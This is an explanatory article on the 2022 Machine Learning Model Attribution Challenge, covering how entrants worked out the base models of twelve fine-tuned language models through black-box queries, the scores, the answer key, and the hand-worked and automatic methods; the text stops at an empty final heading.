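# The Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge of 2022

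## What the contest asked and how it was run

The Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge (MLMAC) was a contest held in August and September 2022. Entrants had to work out which publicly available model, if any, each of twelve anonymous language models was based on. They could only send text to the anonymous models and read the output. *Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge* (Merkhofer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023) gives the organisers' account of the set-up and results.

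A language model is a program that continues text. The user supplies some opening words, called the prompt, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The added words are called the continuation. The probabilities depend on millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts a large body of text well. Few organisations can afford to train a model from scratch, but some that have done so released theirs for others to use or adapt. These are called base models, and GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, is one example.

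Fine-tuning, the second step, takes much less computation. It means training a base model further on a smaller, specialised set of texts, such as film reviews or song lyrics, until its continuations resemble them. The fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights and keeps much of what the base model learned, but its output isn't labelled with the base model's name. Attribution means identifying which base model a fine-tuned model came from.

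Publishers of fine-tuned models often don't say which base model they used. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts hundreds of thousands of shared models, lets publishers name the base model on a model's page. An undated count in Hugging Face's *Base model explorer* lists 336,632 models that name one, about 38% of the total, and 550,293 that don't. Some of the models that don't are themselves base models, so the number of fine-tuned models missing this information is lower than 550,293.

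### Attribution, detection and watermarking

Attribution is the task of identifying which of many models wrote a text, usually when the text is already known to be machine-written. It differs from detection, which is the task of determining whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Detection is itself difficult. Merkhofer and colleagues cite research in which machine-written text fooled even trained readers about 30% of the time.

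Attribution also differs from watermarking, in which a developer deliberately builds a mark into a model or its output so that others can recognise the origin later. In theory, a watermark would certify that a particular model had produced a piece of text, according to Robust Intelligence's (2024) notes on a conference talk. Merkhofer and colleagues observed that few developers inserted one. Attribution relies instead on traces that nobody planted, such as a tendency to repeat phrases or an ability to handle some languages and not others. Merkhofer and colleagues expected attribution to remain useful even if watermarks became common, because adversaries would try to evade them.

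### The scenario and its purposes

The organisers built the contest around an imagined investigation. An adversary offers a language model through an interface where anyone can send a prompt and read the continuation, but the weights stay hidden (black-box access). Because training from scratch is so expensive, the adversary has probably fine-tuned somebody else's model. The investigator has full access to a set of likely base models and wants to identify the right one in few queries (single prompts sent to the interface), since many queries might attract the adversary's attention.

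In this scenario, the base models have no watermarks, which makes the task harder, but the adversary has made no particular effort to disguise where the fine-tuned model came from, which makes it easier. Robust Intelligence, a security company that helped organise the contest, described the adversary as "naive" and as having stolen the model in its announcement, *Introducing the ML Model Attribution Challenge* (2022). Merkhofer and colleagues allow for a wider range of cases, including one where the adversary has violated the licence of a freely available model.

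They give several reasons for wanting to know the base model. Knowing it can reveal what data went into the original training, how large the model is and what weaknesses it may have inherited. It could also expose theft of a proprietary model or a breach of an open model's licence, and might offer clues to the adversary's affiliations. The announcement put more weight on influence campaigns, in which somebody fine-tunes a model to spread misinformation in bulk. It suggested that an investigator who knew the base model might predict what else the campaign's model would produce. Merkhofer and colleagues were more careful about the scale of the problem and wrote that it was unclear how widely people used language models to deceive.

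Deepesh Chaudhari, who founded the contest, argued in the announcement that the datasets and design decisions behind a model leave faint patterns in its output, which he called "a bit like fingerprints." He distinguished this work sharply from detecting synthetic text and presented it as a step towards international monitoring of AI systems. He had in mind a research programme on misinformation at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body concerned with nuclear energy.

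In an essay the following year, Chaudhari compared tracing AI-generated text to nuclear forensics, which traces unauthorised nuclear material back to its source. An international working group of laboratory scientists, police and regulators supports nuclear forensics, and he wanted a similar collective effort for AI. He argued that tracing a harmful system to its source would make legal action possible and deter others, since investigators could tell the people behind a campaign, "We have traced this attack back to you." He also thought independent attribution research was necessary because the watermarking commitments that American AI companies had made to the White House did not explicitly cover text. One of his proposals was an international exercise in which research teams would attribute samples of text and then compare their answers with the companies' own watermarks.

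Chaudhari conceded two weaknesses in the comparison: AI technology is far more widely available than nuclear technology, and knowing which model somebody used does not reveal why they used it. The first weakness is serious because attribution of the kind MLMAC tested leads only to the base model and whoever released it. The person who fine-tuned it may be anyone who could obtain a copy, which for a free download such as GPT-2 means almost anyone. Attribution would narrow the suspects much more if the base model were proprietary and only a few people could have had access to it. The nuclear comparison therefore fits a stolen model better than an influence campaign running on open software.

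### The models and the interface

Entrants knew the twelve fine-tuned models only by number. The twelve base models had names, which Dhanani and Rafi (2022), in *Artificial Interrogation for Attributing Language Models*, list in full:

- GPT-2, the larger GPT-2 XL, and DistilGPT-2, a small model trained to imitate GPT-2
- GPT-Neo (125 million weights) and GPT-J (six billion)
- BLOOM in two sizes, named for 350 million and 2.5 billion weights
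- OPT (350 million)
- CodeGen, for computer code
- DialoGPT, for conversation
- XLNet
- Multilingual MiniLM

Some of these models should be easy to tell apart, such as one for computer code and one for conversation. Others, such as the small and large versions of GPT-2, are closely related and differ much less.

Entrants could download the base models from MLMAC's *Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge* page on Hugging Face, run them on their own computers, inspect the probabilities behind each word and change the settings. They could also use the models' public documentation. Calls to the base models through the contest's interface did not count towards an entrant's total, but Lucas (2022), in *An Unsuccessful Approach to LLM Attribution*, recalls running into Hugging Face's own usage limit. For the fine-tuned models, the interface counted every call and returned only text.

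Each answer paired fine-tuned models with base models. The organisers warned that the pairing might not be one-to-one. Two fine-tuned models could share a base model, a base model could go unused, and a fine-tuned model could come from none of the twelve base models, making the correct answer "None". Merkhofer and colleagues illustrate this with five fine-tuned models, numbered 1 to 5, and five base models, labelled A to E. Models 1, 2, 4 and 5 pair with A, B, C and D, model 3 pairs with "None", and E is unused.

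This rule limits what an entrant can gain by elimination. If every base model had exactly one descendant, there would be about 479 million possible answer sheets, and each confident match would narrow the choice for the rest. With thirteen options open for each of twelve models, there are about 23 trillion, and a confident match for model 1 does not narrow the choice for model 2. Random guessing would average just under one correct pair, which is a baseline for judging the scores.

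### The fixed temperature

Entrants could choose the prompt but not the settings that controlled how the interface turned probabilities into words. The most important setting was the temperature, which the organisers fixed at 3.0. A higher temperature makes a model's choice of the next word more random.

Suppose a model gives the possible next words the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be words or parts of words.) At temperature T the chance of choosing word i becomes

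qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + … + pₙ^(1/T))

The formula raises each probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that they add up to 1 again. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely words, and higher ones bring all the words closer to an equal chance. At 3.0 the formula takes the cube root of each probability, which greatly shrinks large differences.

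GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. If one word has a probability of 0.9 and the other 50,256 share the remaining 0.1 equally, each of the others has about 0.000002, so the first word is about 450,000 times likelier than any one of them. Taking cube roots changes these values to about 0.965 and 0.0126, which reduces the ratio to 77 to 1. The cube roots for the other words add up to about 632, so the first word gets only about 0.15% of the total. The model now chooses it about once in 650 attempts instead of nine times in ten, and the continuation becomes gibberish.

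Text generators often avoid this by discarding all but the most likely words before choosing. If only the top 50 remain in the example, the other 49 add up to about 0.62, and the most likely word has about a 61% chance of being chosen. The text would still be erratic, but it would keep much of what is distinctive about the model's output. The difficulty of the contest therefore depended heavily on whether such a cut-off applied, which Merkhofer and colleagues do not say. They do report that several fine-tuned models gave the same continuation as a base model for some ordinary prompts. That would be almost impossible if words were chosen from the full vocabulary at a temperature of 3.0, so a cut-off or another feature of the interface probably limited the randomness.

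### Ranking and prizes

The organisers ranked entries by the number of correct pairs. They broke ties in favour of the entry with the fewest queries to the fine-tuned models, and then in favour of the earlier submission. An entrant with seven correct pairs and a million queries would therefore have beaten one with six pairs and ten queries, even though the imagined adversary would have been far more likely to notice the million queries. The tie-breaks decided the order of second, third and fourth place, which all went to entrants with the same number of correct pairs.

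First prize was $3,000 and second prize $1,500. The three best student entries each earned $1,500 towards travel, plus free admission to one of two conferences: CAMLIS 2022, on machine learning in information security, or SaTML 2023, on secure and trustworthy machine learning. These sums come to $9,000, and Robust Intelligence advertised a total of up to $10,000. Winners had to publish their methods to collect a prize, though a blog post was enough. Much of what is known about how entrants approached the task comes from accounts they published.

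### Organisers, funders and dates

The sources differ on who ran the contest, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, is the only organisation that appears in all of them. Robust Intelligence listed itself, MITRE, Microsoft Security, Hugging Face and the Lincoln Network, a think tank later renamed the Foundation for American Innovation. Dhanani and Rafi, who entered the contest, add Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation. The organisers' report has authors from MITRE, Hugging Face, Robust Intelligence and the Plaintext Group, where Chaudhari was a senior fellow, but none from Microsoft or the Lincoln Network. In an essay, Chaudhari credits "MITRE and the AI Threats Working Group" with starting the contest.

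Merkhofer and colleagues thank Schmidt Futures and the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, for paying for the contest's logistics, prizes and travel grants. This suggests that Schmidt Futures was a funder, though any role it had in organising the contest is less clear. The Mercatus Center later gave Chaudhari a separate grant for his work on attribution.

The contest opened on 12 August 2022 at the AI Village of DEF CON, an annual hacker convention. It had been announced three days earlier as a four-week contest ending on 9 September. Merkhofer and colleagues report, without explanation, that it ran for five weeks and closed on 16 September, so the organisers evidently extended it. They also mention a further round in November and December 2022 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, but they do not describe it or include its results in their published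 scores.

### The connection with SaTML 2023

The first IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML 2023) took place in Raleigh, North Carolina, from 8 to 10 February 2023. MLMAC's subject suited the conference well, since its call for papers, *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2022), listed the forensic analysis of machine-learning systems among its topics. But papers were due on 1 September 2022, more than two weeks before the contest closed, so a paper on the final results could not have met the deadline.

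The contest offered students travel grants to the SaTML conference, and Dhanani and Rafi state that they received $2,000 to present their work there. This differs from the organisers' account. Merkhofer and colleagues write that the student awards were worth $1,500 and went to the top three teams, but Dhanani and Rafi finished fourth. They thank the SaTML team for the grant, so it may have come from the conference itself. Their paper dates from November 2022, before the conference, so it is good evidence that they planned to present but cannot confirm that they did.

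It is also uncertain whether MLMAC was an official SaTML competition. Microsoft's *Announcing the Winners of the MICO Competition* (2023) says the conference accepted three competitions, including MICO, a contest about inferring which records a model had trained on, but does not name the other two. MLMAC may have been one of them, perhaps through its Kaggle round, but the travel grants alone do not establish this.

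The organisers' report is not in the conference proceedings, according to the table of contents from IEEE (2023) and the list of papers in *SaTML 2023* (2023) from dblp, a computer-science bibliography. Hyrum Anderson of Robust Intelligence, who co-wrote the report, is listed in both for a different paper. Merkhofer and colleagues posted the report on the preprint server arXiv on 13 February, three days after the conference ended, and revised it twice that week. The arXiv entry does not mention a conference. The organisers may have discussed their findings in Raleigh, but these records do not show that they did.

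## The scores, and the best entries, which were worked out by hand

Thirteen teams submitted answers. Pranjal Aggarwal won with seven correct pairs out of twelve. Three entrants tied on six, and the tie-break on queries placed Youlong Ding second, Hieu Minh Nguyen third and Farhan Dhanani fourth. The top three worked by hand, writing prompts, reading the continuations and reasoning about which base model could have produced them. Dhanani's entry was automatic. The table gives the results from Merkhofer and colleagues, with usernames for the entrants who did not publish their methods.

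| Place | Entrant | Correct (of 12) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pranjal Aggarwal | 7 | 1,212 |
| 2 | Youlong Ding | 6 | 168 |
| 3 | Hieu Minh Nguyen ("Jordine") | 6 | 244 |
| 4 | Farhan Dhanani | 6 | 1,084 |
| 5 | sheetal57 | 5 | 604 |
| 6 | curranjanssens | 4 | 516 |
| 7 | ogozuacik | 4 | 13,825 |
| 8 | nick-jia | 3 | 12 |
| 9 | Joseph Lucas | 3 | 843 |
| 10 | ambrishrawat | 3 | 1,725 |
| 11 | oleszko | 2 | 11 |
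| 12 | ri638 | 1 | 0 |
| 13 | Saifulislamsalim79 | 0 | 2 |

The organisers also ran an automatic baseline, which got six pairs right with 500,000 queries. They listed it in their results although it was not competing, which explains why Lucas, in *An Unsuccessful Approach to LLM Attribution*, gives his place as tenth out of fourteen.

Sending some queries helped. The four teams that sent twelve or fewer averaged 1.5 correct pairs, while the other nine averaged 4.9. But among those nine, the teams that sent more queries did not score better. The four that sent the fewest (168 to 604) averaged 5.25 correct pairs, and the five that sent the most (843 to 13,825) averaged 4.6. The team with 13,825 queries got only one more pair right than the team with twelve. The teams used different methods, so their scores don't show how much any one method would gain from extra queries. Merkhofer and colleagues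 left that question open, especially for automatic methods.

Ding used 168 queries, or 14 per model, while Aggarwal used 101 per model. An investigator trying to avoid an adversary's attention might well prefer Ding's result, even though it had one fewer correct pair.

### Awards

The top four entrants were all students. By the organisers' account, Aggarwal would have earned $4,500 in cash and travel money, Ding $3,000 and Nguyen $1,500. Dhanani and Rafi report a $2,000 travel grant, which does not fit that account. If one of the top three had declined an award, it might have passed to Dhanani, but Robust Intelligence had also announced student awards of $1,500 each, $500 less than the grant. The grant therefore more likely came separately from the SaTML conference.

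Nguyen's *A Solution to The Model Attribution Challenge* describes the contest as part of SaTML 2023 and links to a presentation there. This is better evidence of a formal connection with the conference than the travel grants are.

### Comparison with chance

Suppose an entrant picks one of the thirteen possible answers at random for each model. The chance of getting exactly k of the twelve right is

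P(k) = C(12, k) × (1/13)^k × (12/13)^(12−k)

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k models out of twelve. The average score is 12/13, or about 0.92. An entrant who guessed in this way would get three or more right about 6% of the time, six or more about once in 8,000 attempts, and seven or more about 9 times in a million.

If all thirteen teams had guessed, there would have been a 55% chance that at least one scored three or more, so a single score of three is weak evidence of skill. But ten teams scored at least three, which luck cannot plausibly explain.

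Random guessing is also a low baseline, because some models were easy to identify. One produced computer code and another repeated itself endlessly, and nine teams attributed each of these correctly. An entrant who recognised those two and guessed the other ten would average about 2.8 correct pairs, and would have about a 1 in 200 chance of reaching six and about a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching seven. The leading entrants almost certainly recognised more than those two.

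The gap between first place and the rest of the top four means much less. An entrant who knew six answers and guessed the other six would have a 38% chance of getting at least one of those right. With only twelve models, the contest could not show that Aggarwal's method was better than Ding's or Nguyen's.

### The answer key

The next table lists the twelve fine-tuned models from most to least often solved. The descriptions of the fine-tuning material are based on the models' names on Hugging Face.

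| Model | Fine-tuning material | Base model | Teams correct (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Computer code in a single language | CodeGen | 9 |
| 10 | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | XLNet | 9 |
| 2 | "Zen" | BLOOM, 2.5 billion | 7 |
| 4 | Stories from Reddit | GPT-2 XL | 5 |
| 0 | Conversations (Persuasion for Good) | DialoGPT | 4 |
| 1 | Tolkien | GPT-Neo | 4 |
| 9 | Literature | GPT-J | 4 |
| 11 | Film reviews (IMDb) | GPT-2 | 4 |
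| 5 | Common-sense statements | DistilGPT-2 | 2 |
| 6 | *Crime and Punishment* | None | 1 |
| 8 | Beatles lyrics | BLOOM, 350 million | 1 |
| 3 | Medical papers on COVID-19 | GPT-2 | 0 |

The thirteen teams gave 50 correct answers out of 156, or 32%. Of the correct answers, 25 were for the code model, the XLNet model and the larger BLOOM model. On the other nine models, the teams were right 21% of the time.

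Model 6 was a Reformer, a type of model not among the listed bases, so the correct answer was "None". Only one team gave it. Outside the contest, an investigator can rarely be sure that the true base model is on the list. Comparing a model with each candidate will always produce a closest match, so the investigator also needs a rule for deciding when that match isn't close enough.

The key also omits one of the twelve base models that entrants could choose from. Ten had descendants in the contest, and Merkhofer and colleagues name only one that had none, OPT-350m. The lists that Dhanani and Rafi and Nguyen give both include Multilingual MiniLM, which is absent from the key. On Hugging Face, Microsoft's *Multilingual-MiniLM-L12-H384* is tagged for 16 languages and for text classification, and it belongs to the BERT family, whose members mainly analyse text instead of continuing it. The organisers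 may have overlooked it when they wrote up the results. The omission does not affect the scores, but it means that two base models had no descendants in the contest.

### How the top three entrants worked

Most of the prompts in the top three entries were ordinary, well-formed language. The entrants looked for differences that they could trace to the base models' training data, for similarities between the outputs of two models, and for differences in how the interface behaved. Merkhofer and colleagues record who used which clue:

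| Clue | Aggarwal | Ding | Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered by the training data | Yes | | |
| Subject of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Languages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Special tokens | Yes | | |
| Length of output | Yes | | Yes |
| Gibberish and repetition | | Yes | Yes |
| Identical continuations | | | Yes |
| Slow loading and failures | | Yes | Yes |

By this account, Aggarwal took his clues from the documentation about each base model and won without matching continuations or timing the interface. Nguyen used the widest range of evidence and gives worked examples for most of it.

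### Dates, subjects and languages

A base model whose training data ends in 2019 has no basis for continuing a prompt about COVID-19 sensibly, and it may name a former president as the current one. Prompts on these subjects could separate older base models, such as GPT-2, from newer ones, such as BLOOM and OPT, both released in 2022.

This reasoning fails if the fine-tuning material is more recent than the base model. GPT-2 is older than the pandemic, but model 3 is a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on medical papers about COVID-19. An entrant who relied on dates would have ruled out the correct answer. This may be one reason why no team solved model 3, though Merkhofer and colleagues do not publish the individual answers that would confirm it.

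In *Matching Pairs*, Foley, Rawat and colleagues (2023) raise the related objection that fine-tuning may erase the properties that hand-made clues depend on. Ambrish Rawat has the same name as the entrant "ambrishrawat", who finished tenth.

The subject of the training data was a more dependable clue for some models. CodeGen was trained on about 119 billion tokens of code in six programming languages. When Nguyen gave it the opening of a fairy tale, it produced something like a programming tutorial. Model 7 behaved similarly. After the prompt "Hi." it wrote what looked like technical documentation for a greeting function, and after a single hash sign it wrote the header of a program file with a software licence. CodeGen was the only base model on the list that specialised in code, so this was enough to match Model 7 to it.

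All three entrants also tested which languages the models could handle, because most of the base models had trained mainly on English, while the BLOOM models had trained on many languages. Merkhofer and colleagues mention prompts in Chinese and Indic languages, and Nguyen used Vietnamese. When he gave model 2 the Vietnamese for "Seahorse is one of the", it continued that seahorses were among the most popular snacks. The claim was false, but Nguyen took the fluent Vietnamese as evidence that the model was based on BLOOM.

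Fluent Vietnamese suggested that a model was based on BLOOM, but not which of BLOOM's two sizes. Seven teams identified the larger version as the base of model 2, but only one identified the smaller version as the base of model 8. Fine-tuning on English song lyrics may have made the smaller model less fluent in other languages. Some entrants worked out that one of the models had been trained on Beatles lyrics, but they could not use this to find its base, because anyone can fine-tune any base model on them.

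### Special tokens and length

Training data often contains special tokens that separate one text from the next. A model trained with one of these markers should treat it as a boundary and begin something new, while a model trained with a different marker may treat it as a meaningless string. One entrant, Aggarwal according to the table, put such markers into prompts. Merkhofer and colleagues do not report whether this identified any model. At best it could have narrowed the choice, because GPT-2 and several models built to resemble it use the same marker. An operator could also remove the markers from incoming prompts.

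The length of the output can reflect a model's design as well as its training. Foley and colleagues give the example of RoBERTa, whose fine-tuned versions often inherit its limit of 512 tokens. Nguyen found differences in length by giving models the start of a numbered list of famous mathematical problems. GPT-2 XL added several items, most of them invented, while smaller models such as GPT-Neo and OPT wrote only "2." and stopped. Model 4 also continued the list, although it drifted into laws of physics, and Nguyen correctly matched it with GPT-2 XL.

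This is weaker evidence than computer code or fluent Vietnamese, because other large models might also continue the list, and fine-tuning on short texts could shorten a model's output.

### Repetition and identical continuations

XLNet tended to write long, repetitive passages. Nguyen suggests this is because its developers intended it mainly as a starting point for fine-tuning. Given the prompt "the best way to", the base model kept repeating itself about healthy meals. Model 10 soon began repeating "visually", and after a hash sign it wrote "Ancient" more than a hundred times. Ding also used repetition as a clue.

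Nguyen's most unusual evidence came from a review of the video game *Hollow Knight*. The reviewer complained about one frustrating area but did not think it ruined the game. Nguyen added an unfinished sentence about the reviewer's opinion and had each model complete it. Every base model in the GPT family produced the word "icky", and so did model 9. This linked model 9 to the family but did not identify a specific member. Merkhofer and colleagues also report that models with the same design but different sizes sometimes gave identical continuations.

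"Icky" is an unlikely word in that position, so the agreement is another sign that something in the interface limited the randomness. It may have reused the same random numbers on every call. Models in the GPT family largely share a vocabulary, so the same random numbers would often select the same word from each of them. If the interface did this, the clue depended partly on the interface, and an operator could remove it by using new random numbers on each call.

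### Slow loading

Ding and Nguyen noticed that two of the fine-tuned models took much longer to load than the others and failed to respond more often. They inferred that these models were large and matched them with the largest base models. GPT-J, the largest on the list, has more than 70 times as many weights as DistilGPT-2, and Nguyen found that it could take several minutes to respond. Slow loading could therefore have completed the identification of model 9, which "icky" had linked only to the GPT family.

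Nguyen argued that differences in internet connection could not explain the delays, because Hugging Face hosted all the models. That was a reasonable inference in the contest, but an adversary would choose the hardware, and a small model on a slow computer could take longer than a large one on a fast computer. Foley and colleagues add that an operator could easily make response times uniform, edit repetition out of the text, or run several models behind one interface. Nguyen also recognised that a more sophisticated adversary could disguise a model's output or filter out any mention of its origin.

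Some clues would be much harder to hide than others. Someone disguising a model could even out its response times by adding a short delay, but couldn't stop a programming assistant from writing code without making it useless. The models in the contest weren't disguised, so the entrants had no reason to prefer clues that are harder to hide.

### Elimination and longer lists

Nguyen found convincing evidence for about half of the models and named five of his matches: CodeGen, XLNet, GPT-J, the larger BLOOM and GPT-2 XL. All five were correct, and they included the four models that the most teams solved. He observed that the base models he could identify had distinctive features, such as training on code, large size or the ability to handle several languages.

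These features were distinctive only among the base models on the list. Writing code identified CodeGen because no other model on the list specialised in it. Foley and colleagues counted more than 12,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in May 2023, and many of those would fit a clue of this kind. Merkhofer and colleagues agreed that the hand methods would not scale to many more base models, especially if those models shared training data. Foley and colleagues point out that GPT-J and OPT both trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Contestants had a similar difficulty with GPT-2 and its close relatives. The four models fine-tuned from GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and DistilGPT-2 drew only 11 correct answers out of a possible 52.

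Elimination is also poorly suited to proving theft. A company that suspects someone of stealing its model needs positive evidence of a match, which ruling out a few public alternatives would not provide. Merkhofer and colleagues accepted that the entrants' clues were not a "fingerprint" of this kind.

Foley and colleagues also object that hand-made clues require expertise that an outside auditor may not have. This is a bigger problem for proprietary models, whose training data and design an outsider may know little about, than for well-documented public models. The entrants found much of what they needed about the public models on Hugging Face.

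Merkhofer and colleagues suggested that the features entrants had found by hand could inform future attribution algorithms. Foley and colleagues tried something similar, turning clues like those in Aggarwal's entry into a fixed decision procedure that correctly attributed five of ten other models.

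## The automatic entries and how they compared outputs

Three automatic solutions have published descriptions, namely Dhanani and Rafi's entry, Joseph Lucas's entry and the organisers' baseline. All three rely on the assumption that a fine-tuned model's output should still resemble its base model's on subjects outside the fine-tuning. An investigator can therefore give every model the same prompts, measure how similar the continuations are, and pair each fine-tuned model with the base model it most resembles.

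The assumption is plausible but not guaranteed. Fine-tuning on film reviews adjusts weights that the model also uses to continue a recipe or a news story, so its output on those subjects can change too.

### Ninety prompts from ten datasets

Dhanani and Rafi give the example of a GPT model fine-tuned on medical texts. It would continue a medical prompt differently from the base model, but should continue a literary prompt similarly. They didn't know what any of the contest's models had been fine-tuned on, so they chose prompts on many subjects, hoping most would fall outside each model's specialty.

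They took nine prompts at random from each of ten public datasets, which included reading-comprehension questions, school exams, sentences for testing grammar, everyday physical reasoning and text in many languages. They also proposed measuring diversity as the number of datasets divided by the number of prompts, times 100. Their own set scores 11.1, and a set with every prompt from a different dataset would score 100. The measure does not account for overlap between datasets. Two of the ten, Rotten Tomatoes and IMDb, consist of film reviews, and models 10 and 11 were fine-tuned on film reviews. For those two models, at least 18 of the 90 prompts were therefore on the subject the method was supposed to avoid.

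Sending ninety prompts to twelve fine-tuned models takes 1,080 queries, close to the 1,084 that the organisers counted. Dhanani and Rafi also sent the prompts to the twelve base models, but those queries didn't count towards the total. They then tried four ways of comparing the continuations.

### Translation scores: BLEU and TER

BLEU and TER score a machine translation by comparing it with a human translation, called the reference. Dhanani and Rafi used the fine-tuned model's continuation as the reference and scored the base model's continuation against it.

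BLEU counts the words and short phrases that two texts share. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, define it for sequences of one to four words as

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the proportion of single words in the scored text that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the proportion of two-word sequences, and so on. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the scored text is "the" repeated seven times and the reference is "The cat is on the mat", p₁ is 2/7, since the reference contains "the" twice. The factor B penalises short texts. It equals 1 if the scored text is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the scored text. A BLEU score of 1 means a perfect match.

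The formula multiplies the four proportions, so the score is zero whenever the texts share no four-word sequence. Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare in a large collection of sentences, but warned that scores for individual sentences were less reliable. Dhanani and Rafi scored each pair of continuations separately and averaged the scores. Two continuations generated at a high temperature seldom share four words in a row, so many of the BLEU scores were probably zero or close to it, unless the software adjusted for this.

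TER, or translation edit rate, counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other:

TER = number of edits / number of words in the reference

An edit can insert, delete or replace one word, or move a run of words to another place. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) gives an example with a 13-word reference. Correcting the translation means moving "this week", replacing both words of "the Saudis" to give "Saudi Arabia", and inserting "American" before the name of a newspaper. That is four edits, so the TER is 4/13, or 31%. A lower TER means a closer match. For each fine-tuned model, Dhanani and Rafi found the base model with the highest average BLEU and the one with the lowest average TER.

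### Word counts and cosine similarity

Their next method ignored word order. They joined each base model's ninety continuations into one long document and represented it as a vector, a list of numbers that records how prominent each word is. They did the same for each continuation from a fine-tuned model, then compared the vectors by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

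The lengths |a| and |b| are the square roots of the sums of the squared entries. Dividing by them prevents a long document from scoring higher just because it contains more words. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, which occur 2, 1 and 0 times in one text and once each in another. The top of the fraction is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, the lengths are √5 and √3, and the similarity is 3/√15, or about 0.77. The similarity is 1 when two texts use words in identical proportions and 0 when they have no words in common.

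Dhanani and Rafi averaged the similarities over a fine-tuned model's ninety continuations and chose the base model with the highest average. This method can use a shared preference for certain words even when no phrases match, but any model tends to produce the same words when given prompts on the same subject.

### One classifier or twelve

The other two methods used classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. The examples were the 1,080 continuations from the base models, each labelled with the model that produced it. Dhanani and Rafi took small language models, such as DistilBERT and RoBERTa, that were already trained on general text and trained them further to identify which base model had produced a continuation.

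In the version they used for their contest submission, a single classifier gave every continuation twelve scores, one for each base model. They averaged these scores over a fine-tuned model's ninety continuations and chose the base model with the highest average.

Dhanani and Rafi point out two disadvantages of the single classifier. It has to be retrained from scratch whenever a base model is added, and it always chooses one of the twelve base models, even if the fine-tuned model came from none of them. They therefore also trained twelve yes-or-no classifiers, one for each base model. Each continuation counted as a vote for the base model whose classifier gave "yes" with the highest confidence, or for "None" if all twelve gave "no". The most common vote decided the attribution.

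This design can give the right answer for a model with no listed base, but its training data made that difficult. Each classifier had 90 examples from its own base model and 990 from the other eleven, so one that always answered "no" would have been right 92% of the time. No examples came from models outside the list, so the classifiers were not trained to recognise them.

### Test results close to chance

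The answer key wasn't available when Dhanani and Rafi tested their methods. To test the translation scores and the word counts, they fine-tuned their own models from the listed base models and tried to attribute them, and they repeated this ten times. To test the classifiers, they divided the base models' continuations into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, rotating until they had tested on every part.

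| Method | What the test scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU and TER | Whole fine-tuned models | 7.1% |
| Word counts and cosine similarity | Whole fine-tuned models | 8.1% |
| Single classifier, four versions | Single continuations from base models | 9.3% to 10.1% |
| Twelve yes-or-no classifiers | Single continuations from base models | 8.8% |

Random guessing among the twelve base models would be right 8.3% of the time. The translation scores and word counts did slightly worse, and the classifiers did slightly better. The best single classifier, based on RoBERTa, got about 109 of the 1,080 continuations right. Guessing would average 90 and reach 109 about one time in fifty. With four versions tested, this result is only weak evidence of skill.

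Dhanani and Rafi concluded that the single classifier worked better than the twelve yes-or-no classifiers and attributed the difference to the lack of examples from outside models. Their figures are too close to support a ranking. When both approaches used DistilBERT, the single classifier scored only half a percentage point higher, a difference of about five continuations.

The single classifier scored close to chance in testing, but the submission made with it got six of the twelve contest models right, which would almost never happen by luck alone. The paper does not explain the difference.

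### Could ninety weak clues add up to six correct answers?

Part of the explanation may be the number of continuations used. In the test, the classifier had to identify a base model from one continuation, while the submission combined ninety. If each continuation carries a slight hint of its origin, the hints add up faster than the random errors. With ninety independent continuations, the combined hint is about √90, or 9.5, times as strong relative to those errors.

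A rough calculation suggests that this isn't enough. Suppose the classifier is right 10.1% of the time for every base model, its errors are spread evenly over the other eleven, and each continuation counts as one vote. Out of ninety votes, the correct base model would average about nine and each wrong one about seven. But with eleven wrong candidates, at least one would often get more than nine by luck, so the correct model would win only about one time in five. The classifier would average about two correct answers in the contest and get six or more only about 1% of the time. If its whole advantage came from a few distinctive base models, it would identify those more reliably, but the expected total would still be only about three.

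Dhanani and Rafi averaged scores, which contain more information than votes. A base model that regularly comes a close second gets no votes but can still have the highest average. Averaging could therefore have raised the result above what the calculation suggests. On the other hand, the test used continuations from the base models themselves, and continuations from fine-tuned models should be harder to attribute. The tests that produced the 7.1% and 8.1% figures already scored whole models, so combining evidence doesn't always help.

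The test accuracies are suspiciously low. CodeGen was trained on computer code, which looks very different from ordinary prose. A classifier that recognised all of CodeGen's continuations and guessed among the other eleven models would score 16.7%, well above anything in the table. *Through the Looking Glass* (Munir, 2021) reports accuracies of 91% to 98% for similar classifiers naming the model behind a text. The high temperature in the contest would have made the task harder, and ninety examples per base model is a small training set. But there may also have been an error in the test, in which case the classifier was better than its measured accuracy.

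They could have helped settle the question by testing the single classifier on whole fine-tuned models, as they had done with the other two methods. Their code is public, and its page, FAST-MT, includes a promise that the contest would release the queries sent to each fine-tuned model. With those queries and the models' continuations, a researcher could repeat the attribution and see how far ahead of the other candidates each chosen base model was.

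For future work, Dhanani and Rafi suggested arranging the prompts in a logical sequence, as an interrogator would. A language model behind this kind of interface keeps no memory between calls, so reordering a fixed list would make no difference. The idea could help if each continuation determined the next prompt, for example one chosen to separate the two base models that were still hardest to tell apart.

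### Lucas's random strings

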